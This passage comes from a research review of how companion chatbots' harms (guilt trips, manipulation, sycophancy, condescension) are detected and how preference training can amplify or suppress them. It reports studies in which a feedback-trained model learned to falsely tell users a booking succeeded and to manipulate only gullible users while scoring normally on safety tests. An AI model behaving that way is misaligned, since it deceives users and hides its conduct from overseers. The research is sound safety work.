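Control was the easiest of the three to detect, probably because it consists of explicit orders and demands. Disregard was the hardest, although it was the most common relational transgression in the Replika excerpts. It often lies in what a reply leaves out, so detecting it requires knowing what the user needed to hear.

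A missing category doesn't explain the zeros for Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, because Llama Guard 3 had all 13 definitions and the researchers also tried adding them to Qwen3Guard. The definitions made both models worse at the simpler task of telling safe from unsafe examples. Llama Guard's F1 on this task fell from 35 to 26, and Qwen3Guard's from 56 to 44. The F1 of gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI designed to follow developers' own policies, rose from 48 to 59. Rewriting the category list therefore seems to help only models designed to follow a custom one.

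CompanionGuard outscores the judges partly because Claude Sonnet 5 produced both CompanionGuard's training labels and the test labels. As a detector, Claude Sonnet 5 itself scored only 57 against its own labels, probably because it had an easier question when labeling. Its instructions then named the one fault to look for, and on that question it agreed almost perfectly with people (a kappa of 0.95 on 390 dialogues). As a detector, it had to choose among all 13 harms with no hint.

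Examples were also labelled "safe" if they lacked the targeted fault, even though they might contain a different one, so some of the detectors' apparent mistakes may be correct. This might explain some of CompanionGuard's false alarms, which occurred on 27% of the safe examples. On the simpler task of telling safe from unsafe, CompanionGuard's F1 was 77. Flagging every example would have scored 76, because most of the examples were unsafe.

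The bigger problem is that CompanionGuard did poorly on conversations with real users. On CompanionHarm, which contains 1,391 real companion dialogues labelled with the same 13 harms, its macro-F1 was 19, compared with 17 for Llama Guard 3 with the definitions added. CompanionGuard had learned from simulated conversations in which one side presses the other, and few people talk to Replika that way.

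### Twenty judges on real conversations

*AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tested 20 language models as judges of 2,123 Replika conversations from Reddit. Each judge had to choose between "no harm" and eight harms adapted from Zhang and colleagues' list. The eight harms include control and manipulation but leave out disregard.

The judges' overall accuracy ranged from 26% for Llama 3 8B to 86% for GPT-4o. About 48% of the conversations were sexual, which most judges recognised easily, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well they detected subtler harms. Ren and colleagues therefore also reported precision, the share of a judge's flags for a given harm that were right. For control, GPT-4o reached 91%, and eight other judges reached 80% or more. For manipulation, the only category in which all 20 judges fell below 80%, the best reached 75%. Precision doesn't measure how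 much manipulation the judges missed, so a judge that flags only blatant cases can still score well.

Qwen3-4B wrongly flagged 3% of the 465 harmless conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 9%, GPT-5.4 flagged 26% and Mistral Medium 3 flagged 90%. Some judges labelled a harmless conversation as physical aggression when the user and Replika were acting out an adventure in which a man drags the user away. Mistral Medium 3 had perfect precision for "no harm" because it chose that label for so few conversations.

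Ordinary conversations would probably cause fewer false alarms. To find candidates, the researchers had run six smaller models over 43,851 conversations and kept ones that at least four of the six had flagged. The harmless conversations in the test were therefore ones that had already misled several models. (If so, those six models should have wrongly flagged at least 67% of them on average, but their published rates average 45%. The selection may have worked differently from how the paper describes it.)

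A more serious weakness is that one person labelled all 2,123 conversations and then revised the labels after seeing the models' answers. Before the revision, the annotator's labels had a kappa of 0.59 with the judges' majority answer. The paper doesn't report the kappa after the revision or how many labels changed. Each time the annotator changed a label to match the majority, every judge in the majority was counted as correct, so the accuracy figures are probably too high. Because manipulation is so disputed, it would have been better if several people had labelled each conversation without seeing the models' answers, as three students did for each film dialogue in MentalManip.

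### Detecting risk factors instead of harm

All these detectors try to decide whether a reply is harmful, but the same reply may harm one person and not another. "I'll miss you" means something different to a user who has stopped seeing friends. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (November 2026), Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft argue that psychological harm depends on a user's circumstances and often builds up over many conversations, so no detector can identify it from a single reply. They suggest detecting specific behaviours that could plausibly lead to harm, rather than harm itself, and then looking for patterns over time.

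They chose eight behaviours. In four of them, a model claims to have consciousness, emotions, a body or a human life story. The others are:

- asking the user to stay or return for the model's own sake (attachment reinforcement)
- presenting itself as better than human relationships or a substitute for them
- promising to agree with the user whatever happens
- helping the user to invade someone else's privacy

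The first of these covers most guilt-tripping at goodbye. One of their examples includes the line "I'm being selfish here, but I like talking to you". The second covers some isolation, and the third covers an extreme form of sycophancy. Condescension and divisive framing aren't on the list.

Their best detector works in two stages. A simple classifier that takes little compute picks out suspicious replies, and a language-model judge then checks only those. On replies labelled by a person, 86% of the detector's flags were right and it found 76% of the cases, averaged over the eight behaviours. It did slightly better than the judge alone, with 73% fewer calls to the judge. On a sample of WildChat, a large collection of ordinary conversations with older ChatGPT models, it made 97% fewer calls because the classifier picked out so few replies.

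Role-play was also a problem here. In the AICompanionBench conversations, the judge alone flagged 27% of Replika's replies for claiming to have a body. Most of the flagged replies contained stage directions between asterisks, which users usually understand as fiction.

The detector uses only the assistant's reply, so the company doesn't have to analyse what users write. That is good for privacy, but it would make it hard to extend the detector to condescension, since replies like the one to the baker look fine without the user's message.

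To study patterns over time, Akpinar and colleagues ran the detector on 705 conversations from people whose chats with AI had involved delusions. When one reply showed attachment reinforcement, the next was about seven times as likely to show it as a reply picked at random. This suggests that repeated flags could identify conversations worth examining. But false alarms can also cluster, since a model that writes stage directions in one reply will probably do so in the next. The researchers also note that nobody has yet tested which patterns predict harm to users.

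### Scoring the whole conversation

ImpactBench, a benchmark led by researchers at MIT and three other institutions, evaluates models on whole conversations. According to MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, it has 809 metrics, each describing one behaviour that is good or bad for people. For each metric, a language model writes three situations and adapts each for a teenager and an adult. A simulated user with a hidden goal then talks to the model under test, raising certain points at planned moments so that every model faces the same difficulties. A judge reads the whole conversation with the description of that one behaviour and decides whether it occurred. Testing ten models produces 48,540 conversations.

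Claude Sonnet 5 did much better when it knew what to look for. If that is because it had only one question to answer, giving the judge one question at a time should help. Experts agreed with the ImpactBench judge in 80.5% of assessments and disagreed in 6.9%. When the judge assessed the same conversations three times, it gave the same verdict every time in 82.5% of cases. In a separate check, a panel of outside experts rated examples for 18 metrics, and their majority verdict matched the judge's in 83.3% of cases. But the experts often disagreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.121 to 0.538 across metrics), so the judge could match the majority and still contradict several of them.

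Some faults are visible only across a whole conversation. In one case, a model gave a balanced answer about a job offer, then gave in to pressure and told the user to turn the offer down. Across all metrics, models showed the good behaviours in 68.7% of tests but avoided the bad ones in only 53.1%.

In emotional conversations, models avoided "soliciting continued engagement" only 1.7% of the time. This is probably one conversation out of 60, since there were ten models and six situations per metric. As with EUDAIMONIA's engagement hooks, some of the failures may have been harmless offers of more help. MIT Media Lab warns that all these scores come from stress tests, which don't measure how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use or how it affects people.

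### How often a flag is right

Suppose an assistant writes 10,000 replies and 1% of them do subtle harm. A judge catches 80% of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, which would be a good result by the standards of the studies above.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| **Harmless** | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| **Total** | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

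Only 80 of the 575 flags (about 14%) are right. Most are wrong because harmless replies are much more common than harmful ones, as with Xiang and colleagues' condescension detector.

Tests usually contain a far larger share of harmful replies than ordinary use does, so a flag is more likely to be right in a test than in ordinary use. In the study by Ben-Zion and colleagues, 12.9% of replies were inappropriate, and 63% of the replies SHIELD flagged were among them. If only 1% of replies had been inappropriate and SHIELD had made errors at the same rates, about 11% of its flags would have been right.

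Overall accuracy can mislead in the same way. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested Replika with simulated users who had conditions such as depression and eating disorders. GPT-5, acting as judge, labelled 15.2% of Replika's replies harmful. Nearly all of these were warm and supportive, such as "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." GPT-5's labels matched a person's for 86.8% of the 250 exchanges checked, but a program that labelled everything harmless would have been right about 85% of the time if harm was about as common in those 250 as in the rest.

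A judge can be very useful for monitoring even if only 14% of the replies it flags are harmful. A team that reads the 575 flagged replies finds 80 harmful ones, and it would have to read about 8,000 randomly chosen replies to find as many. But the judge shouldn't block replies by itself, because it would block six harmless ones for every harmful one. A company also shouldn't treat a single flag as a sign that a user is in trouble, because if false alarms were independent, 92% of conversations with 50 harmless replies would contain at least one false alarm.

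Researchers can mislead readers by reporting the judge's flag rate as the rate of harm. In the example, the judge flags 5.75% of replies, nearly six times the true rate of 1%. If another assistant did harm twice as often, in 2% of replies, the judge would flag 6.5% of its replies, and the two assistants would look almost the same.

Researchers can correct for this if they know the judge's error rates:

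true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share of harm caught − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.0575 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or 1%. When harm is rare, though, a small error in the false-alarm rate can change the result a lot. If the judge's real false-alarm rate were 4% instead of 5%, the same flags would mean that 2.3% of replies were harmful. Researchers therefore need to measure false alarms on ordinary conversations like the ones they are studying, since a rate from a stress test or from Reddit may be different. To learn how much the judge missed, they also need people to read some of the replies it didn't flag.

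## How preference training can reward these behaviours

Preference training can teach an assistant to flatter people or plead with them to stay, even though developers rarely intend this. It can happen if the people comparing the assistant's replies choose the flattering or pleading ones slightly more often than the others. The usual training method can turn that slight preference into a strong habit.

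### From choices to scores

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe the usual method of preference training before proposing a simpler one. In the usual method, a reward model learns from raters' choices between pairs of replies. This model is often a copy of the assistant, altered to produce a single score instead of text.

The Bradley-Terry formula connects the scores to the choices. If reply A has the score r(A) and reply B has the score r(B), then

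probability that a rater picks A = e<sup>r(A)</sup> ÷ (e<sup>r(A)</sup> + e<sup>r(B)</sup>)

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding 5 to both doesn't change the probability. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible under this formula.

Suppose a companion app's raters compare pairs of goodbyes that are identical except that one ends with "It'll be so lonely here without you". They choose the guilt-laden version 55% of the time. To match that, the reward model has to score it higher by

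gap = ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45) ≈ 0.20

where ln is the natural logarithm. The gap doesn't record why people chose as they did. It would be 0.20 if every rater was nearly indifferent, and also if 55% loved the line and 45% found it creepy.

### From scores to habits

The developer then trains the assistant to write replies that score well. With nothing to hold it back, the assistant could drift into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the original assistant. Training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

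average score − β × (distance from the original assistant)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the new assistant gives every reply the same probability as the original did, and grows as their probabilities become more different. β (beta) is the weight of the penalty, so a small β lets the assistant change a lot.

This problem has an exact solution. For any message,

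new probability of a reply = original probability × e<sup>score ÷ β</sup> ÷ Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z is the same for both goodbyes, so it drops out when we compare them, and training multiplies the odds of the guilt-laden one by e<sup>gap ÷ β</sup>. With a β of 0.1, that is about 7.4. If the original assistant ended 2% of its goodbyes this way, the odds go from 2:98 to about 15:98, and the 2% habit becomes a 13% habit.

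The table gives the result for other levels of preference and other penalties, always starting from 2%.

| Raters choosing the guilt-laden ending | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.04% |
| 50% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 55% | 3% | 13% | 53% |
| 60% | 4% | 54% | 99% |

The example assumes that every guilt-laden goodbye scores exactly 0.20 more than its plain version, that the reward model reproduces the raters' choices perfectly, and that training reaches the exact solution, though in practice training only gets close. The example also uses only one score, whereas developers usually combine several.

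The 55% is also invented, and it may be too high. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, people who read a guilt-laden goodbye were much more inclined to quit the app than people who read a neutral one. If raters felt the same way, the 45% row would apply and training would nearly eliminate the guilt trip. The teaser ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") didn't put people off, so it seems more likely to survive training. This is a guess, because nobody has asked raters to compare these lines in pairs.

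Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that, if scores vary from reply to reply, training makes a behaviour more common exactly when replies that show it have a higher average value of e<sup>score ÷ β</sup> than replies that don't. Because of the exponential, a few very high scores can outweigh many low ones. Guilt trips could therefore become more common even if most scored badly, as long as a few touching ones scored extremely well. The size of the change also depends on how often the original assistant shows the behaviour, so training has little to amplify if the assistant almost never pleads with people.

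Rafailov and colleagues' shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), does without a separate reward model. They rearranged the exact solution to express a reply's score in terms of how much more probable the reply has become:

score = β × ln(new probability ÷ original probability) + β × ln Z

Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula cancels the Z term, because it is the same for both replies. A developer can then train the assistant directly on the raters' choices, by making the chosen reply more probable relative to the rejected one. DPO is simpler to run but has the same optimal solution, so under the same assumptions a 55% preference for guilt trips would still raise their share of replies from 2% to 13%.

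### When agreeing scores higher than correcting

Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on sycophancy. They used factual questions in which the user either suggested a wrong answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or disputed a reply. For each question, a model wrote 64 replies that went along with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions.

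They then used the scores for best-of-N selection, in which the assistant writes N replies to a message and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger N means stronger selection. As N grew, the selected replies became more sycophantic where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic where correction had scored higher.

Preference training can reduce sycophancy as well as increase it. On these questions, corrections scored higher than agreement more than half the time. Still, an assistant agreed with users' mistakes more often after the full training process than before preference training.

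Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the message also rates the replies, because that person is likely to share the mistake. But the thumbs-up button works much like this, and Cheng and colleagues' participants gave higher ratings to a chatbot that took their side.

### Training on the user's thumbs

Paid raters mostly judge replies to other people. Developers also get free ratings from users, who press thumbs up or thumbs down on replies to their own messages. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated what could happen if a developer trained a model on these user ratings.

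The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, a small open model with safety training, and had other language models play its users. They trained it with a method related to DPO that learns from single replies marked good or bad. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Simulated users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the assistant learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In another setting, users described an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave good ratings to replies that encouraged them. The assistant learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

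Probably not everyone who tells a chatbot about a drug problem wants encouragement, so the researchers then made only some of the users reward it. Background notes implied that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the assistant learned to encourage them and still gave everyone else sensible advice. The same happened when the notes didn't describe anyone as gullible.

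The formula helps explain this because it applies to each message separately, and the message includes whatever the assistant knows about the user. Training can therefore make a habit very common with one kind of person and leave it rare with another. Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way, since the assistant usually knows nothing about them.

A developer might not notice this behaviour, because the assistant that targeted 2% of users scored the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. When the researchers used a second model to remove bad conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but began to talk people out of travelling, which is a subtler form of manipulation.

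The experiments used only simulated users, and the researchers decided in advance what those users would reward. The results are good evidence of what training does with such feedback, but they don't show how many real people would give it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had to reverse the results. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was flattering people and also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a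 day.

The update added a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that this led to replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

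OpenAI's tests had looked good. The small group of users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, as one would expect if users' approval was part of the problem. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this "the wrong call".

This is the best-documented case of a real assistant becoming more sycophantic after a change in training, but it wasn't a controlled experiment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The company hasn't published a comparison with a model trained the same way but without the thumbs data.

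### What Claude's users approved of

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) compared users' ratings with the scores of a preference model, also called a reward model. Most of the data came from Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked.

One study examined 1.5 million conversations for any that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. The study's term for this is disempowerment. Severe cases of the most common type, false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The rates are approximate because a language model classified the conversations.

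In some of the flagged conversations, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" over dozens of messages and told the users "you deserve better". Some users seem to have ended relationships because of this. Some of the descriptions may have been accurate, but Claude had heard only the users' side.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumb up or down. For each of the three types of risk, conversations flagged as moderate or severe had a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were well below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's words or adopted its judgments, often because they regretted doing so. A common complaint about messages Claude had drafted was "it wasn't me". But users who seemed to have adopted a false belief gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

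Training Claude on these thumbs ratings alone would probably have made such replies more common. To test a standard preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, and kept the 360 most likely to get one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and the researchers used the preference model for best-of-N selection among them.

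Stronger selection hardly changed the share of disempowering replies. The preference model didn't strongly favour these replies, although users' thumbs ratings might suggest it would. It also didn't reliably remove them, and it sometimes scored one above an available reply that wasn't disempowering. This fits OpenAI's account, in which the main reward signal restrained sycophancy but users' thumbs ratings didn't.

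Neither half of the comparison is conclusive. Each thumbs-up or thumbs-down applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. People who ask "am I wrong?" may just be glad of a clear reply. The 360 conversations were artificial, and the model that labelled the replies sometimes treated the same advice differently depending on whether Claude had added something like "but you know best".

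### A chatbot that learned to say goodbye

Training on users' approval doesn't always produce a clingy assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot to earn "love" reactions, the hearts that users can leave on a message. Only about one message in a thousand gets one. They trained a reward model to predict these reactions and added its score, with either a small or a larger weight, to the usual scores for helpfulness and safety. They then tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

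| | No weight on love | Small weight | Larger weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |

The chatbot became more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. It also said goodbye much more often, because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. In one of the paper's examples, a user says hello and the high-scoring reply is "Hello! It was nice chatting with you", followed by good wishes for the rest of the day.

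This is the opposite of what PolyBuzz and Talkie do when someone tries to leave. The difference may come from what each company rewards, since training a companion to prolong conversations could teach it to discourage goodbyes. But De Freitas and colleagues couldn't tell whether those apps' pleading came from training at all. Meta had chosen love reactions partly because people who left more of them were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week later. That correlation didn't mean that training on love reactions would reward whatever kept people coming back, and it produced a chatbot that kept encouraging people to leave.

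The extra goodbyes could still hurt users. When a user said that their day was going badly, one high-scoring reply offered sympathy and a list of resources but no longer ended by asking what was on their mind. Someone who wanted to talk might well feel brushed off. Han and colleagues didn't study how such replies made people feel. Only the version with the larger weight said "bye" repeatedly.

### Reward models and African American Language

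A reward model can also score some people's English lower than others'. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, also called African American English. They took 1,843 messages, each with a better and a worse reply, and used a set of rules to translate the messages and replies into the dialect. They then checked whether the models still scored the better reply higher.

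All 17 reward models did worse when the replies were translated into African American Language, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. Some of the mistakes would matter to a user. For the question "Where can I euthanize my sick dog?", one reward model scored a sympathetic reply that suggested a vet above a refusal, but it scored the refusal higher when the replies were in African American Language.

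The reward models also gave higher scores to replies in what the study calls White Mainstream English, even when the user wrote in African American Language. An assistant trained on such scores would learn to answer everyone in standard English. In Fleisig and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5's replies similarly kept few features of the user's dialect.

It isn't clear that this second pattern is a fault. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. The rule-based translations were also only moderately natural, so the reward models may have scored them lower partly because the writing was awkward. On pairs of texts that people had written or translated, nine reward models scored the African American Language version higher, six scored the mainstream version higher and two showed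 no significant difference.

The loss of accuracy is more worrying, because a reward model that can't distinguish good replies from bad ones in someone's dialect is a poor basis for training an assistant to help that person. Mire and colleagues found a bias in the scores, but they didn't train an assistant on them, so it is only an inference that the bias would lead an assistant to exclude anyone.

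### Sycophancy from data that looks harmless

In the cases so far, a developer could at least have examined what people were rewarding. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, August 2026) reports a case where doing so wouldn't have helped.

Researchers examined OLMo 3 7B, a model whose developers publish its training data and the versions from each training stage. They asked it 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then pushed back with lines such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before direct preference optimisation (DPO) and 32% of the time afterwards.

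For about half of OLMo's training pairs, the developers used a large model, Qwen3-32B, to write every chosen reply and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, to write every rejected reply. They expected OLMo to learn from the difference in quality. But the large model also gave in to pushback 22.5 times as often as the tiny one, and OLMo seems to have learned to give in too, even though no human rater had preferred the sycophantic replies.

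Training on these pairs produced a model that gave in to users, although almost nothing in the data looked like giving in. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and the researchers found just 11 in which a user corrected a fact, none of them sycophantic. When exactly one of the two replies accepted a user's false claim, that reply was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time, so the training should, if anything, have discouraged giving in.

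The strongest evidence comes from swapping the labels. Training on the large-and-tiny pairs alone gave a rate of 35%, which fell to 0.6% when the tiny model's replies became the chosen ones. The researchers also trained on 15 pairings of nine models from three families, and the ratio between the two models' sycophancy in each pairing predicted the result fairly well. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious examples made little difference, because the signal was spread thinly across the whole collection.

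This conflicts with the simplest reading of Shapira and colleagues' argument, in which raters reward agreement and training amplifies it, but both routes can exist. The second isn't inevitable, since another open model, Tülu 3, became slightly less sycophantic after DPO on pairs drawn from a mixture of models. Blank and colleagues trained only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested only factual questions, so it's unclear how much of the sycophancy in commercial assistants comes from this.

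### From sycophancy to condescension

The evidence that preference training can reward sycophancy comes from controlled training experiments and a real product, while the evidence for manipulation comes from studies with simulated users. None of these studies trained an assistant on preferences and then measured whether it talked down to people more. There are only reasons to expect an effect on condescension, and some suggest that training would increase it while others suggest that training would reduce it.

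Paid raters might reward the warm tone of a reply like the one to the baker, and if 55% of them did, the arithmetic would be the same as for the guilt trip. But users might penalise such a reply. Those who were calm when ChatGPT told them to "take a breath" complained about it, and some of them presumably pressed thumbs down. Since people also like flattery, training on users' thumbs could make an assistant more sycophantic and less condescending at the same time. Attributing GPT-5.2's soothing tone to preference training would be a guess.

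Condescension might also spread through data that looks harmless, as sycophancy did with OLMo. If the model that writes the chosen replies patronises people more often than the one that writes the rejected replies, the assistant could learn to do the same, even from pairs about cooking and tax. Blank and colleagues' method could test this, with a measure of condescension in place of the factual questions.

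The formula itself can also reward exclusion, because a reward model trained in the usual way gives each reply one score for everybody. In an invented example, raters compare a reply that says "your husband" with one that says "your partner". Among the 95% of raters who don't mind either way, 55% pick "husband" because it sounds more natural. Among the 5% whom the word leaves out, only 10% pick it. "Husband" therefore wins 52.75% of the time, and training with a β of 0.1 triples its odds, although nine in ten of the people it excludes preferred "partner". A model that knew the user had a wife could learn to make an exception.

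Divisive framing lies somewhere in between. Apart from the ratings of Claude's conversations, the nearest evidence comes from *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), a study that trained language models to win over simulated audiences. In its election setting, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 12.5% more populist rhetoric and 22.3% more disinformation, even though the models had been told to stick to the truth. Populist rhetoric is close to divisive framing because it typically sets ordinary people against an elite. But these models were writing campaign messages for a crowd, and an assistant advising one woman about her sister may learn to behave differently.

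## How training can suppress them, and what that costs

Preference training strengthens whatever raters favour, so the most direct remedy is to change who chooses the preferred replies, or when. A developer can have a model choose according to written rules, ask people other than the user, or wait to ask the user until they know how the advice turned out.

### Changing who chooses

Anthropic introduced the first method in 2022 under the name constitutional AI. A grading model reads two replies and a written principle, such as "prefer the reply that makes it easier for the user to leave", and picks the reply that better follows the principle. Its choices then train the reward model, alongside or instead of the raters' choices.

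Adding a grading model's choices to the raters' can have a large effect. In the invented example of the companion app, raters chose the guilt-laden goodbye 55% of the time, and training with a β of 0.1 multiplied its odds by about 7. Suppose a grading model chooses it only 10% of the time, and the developer gives the model's choices and the raters' equal weight. The guilt-laden goodbye is then chosen in 32.5% of comparisons. The gap in scores becomes ln(0.325 ÷ 0.675), or about −0.73, and training divides the goodbye's odds by about 1,500.

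Training also magnifies the grader's mistakes. If the grader sometimes mislabels a harmless "I'll miss you, sleep well" as a guilt trip, so that the line wins 45% of comparisons instead of 50%, the same training would cut it from 20% of goodbyes to about 3%. Graders do make such mistakes. CompanionSafe's guard did far worse on real conversations than on the simulated ones it was trained on.

Asking people other than the user to rate replies helps when the harm falls on someone outside the conversation. A man may be pleased to hear that his sister is toxic, but she would rate the reply differently. Developers can't ask her, so they need another person or a model to judge the reply from her point of view.

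Collecting ratings later would catch advice that people like at first and then regret, but it won't help when they never find out that something they believe is false. Claude's users already gave lower ratings when they seemed to have acted on its words, but not when they had adopted a false belief. Users may also blame the wrong party. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, cite research in which sycophantic AI made people's dealings with other humans seem worse over time. Someone who comes to find their friends difficult in this way will probably blame the friends rather than the AI.

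### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

The 29 October 2026 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for its models, is built around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) ruled out using its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" and for undermining human autonomy. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says this red line hasn't changed. It would cover a campaign to isolate someone, but it doesn't seem meant for an assistant that says "Please don't leave" once. The new value of human agency comes closer to covering that, since under it the model should strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

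To avoid sycophancy, the model should approach questions objectively unless a user or developer explicitly asks it to take a side. It shouldn't infer such a request from what they seem to want to hear.

The Model Spec is less clear about condescension. It used to include a style rule against condescending or patronising language, but the October revision retired most of the detailed style guidance and let style adapt to people's preferences. The new text does warn that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it mustn't treat its prediction of their regret as a decision they have already made. By that standard, an assistant could warn the baker that her letter may damage her relationship with her landlord, but would then have to write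 it.

The October 2025 version told the assistant to support people's ties to others and to avoid encouraging isolation or emotional dependence on itself. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified what kinds of relational interaction are appropriate with teenagers.

Most of the Model Spec consists of defaults that users can override, some only explicitly and others through context alone. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. The possessive vampire is therefore probably allowed. Mowshowitz mainly complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in hard cases.

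The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on describing a character and explaining the reasons behind it. It tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason, and to appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Companies that build on Claude may not make it demean users in ways those users wouldn't want. The constitution also counts unrequested lecturing and assuming bad intent on thin evidence as failures of excessive caution.

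It says more about reliance than about condescension. Claude shouldn't flatter people or try to maximise their engagement or dependence, but it may accept the kind of reliance a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a working spreadsheet may not want to learn how to make one, unlike a person who has said they want to learn. If a user relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give that support while showing that it cares about the user having other people to turn to.

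The phrase "on reflection" is open to wide interpretation, because to apply it Claude has to guess what a wiser version of the user would want. OpenAI warns its own models not to mistake that guess for the user's decision. The two companies' texts may not differ much in practice, because Anthropic also tells Claude to respect people's choices. But a developer that put too much weight in training on what people would want on reflection might well make its model paternalistic.

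### Whether models follow the rules

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how far models from three companies fell short of their makers' rules.

The researchers split the documents into 118 statements: 46 from OpenAI's Model Spec, 49 from Anthropic's 2023 constitution and 23 from rules Google's researchers wrote in 2022 for a chatbot called Sparrow. GPT-4.1 invented situations that would test each statement and turned them into prompts. The researchers kept 20 prompts per statement, or 2,360 in total, and collected replies from 16 models. A judge then decided whether each reply followed the statement.

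The main test was lenient, because each company's model judged its own compliance with that company's rules. Anthropic's model scored 81.6%, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%. Google's score is the least fair, because its model was tested against the Sparrow rules, which were written years earlier for a different system. All the models tested are now old.

The rule on condescension was one of OpenAI's 46 statements, so it had only 20 prompts, which is too few for a precise score. If a model passed 16 of 20, its true pass rate on similar prompts could be from about 58% to 92%.

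Ahmed and colleagues looked closely at two of OpenAI's rules. Under one, refusals should usually be a single sentence and never preachy. Anthropic's models followed OpenAI's rules better overall than OpenAI's own models did, but they did badly on this one because many of their refusals were long and included comments that readers could take as judgmental. GPT-4.1 did well because its refusals were brief.

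The other told the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm, without being judgmental, by admitting its lack of expertise and giving only generic advice. Most models got low scores. Some had explained how to do CPR, and the judges marked this as a violation because the instructions weren't generic. Training a model on those verdicts would have taught it to give a disclaimer to someone whose father had just collapsed.

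OpenAI has since built its own test, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. Developers can use such a test to find replies that break a rule, but not to judge whether the rule is good.

### Giving the other people a veto

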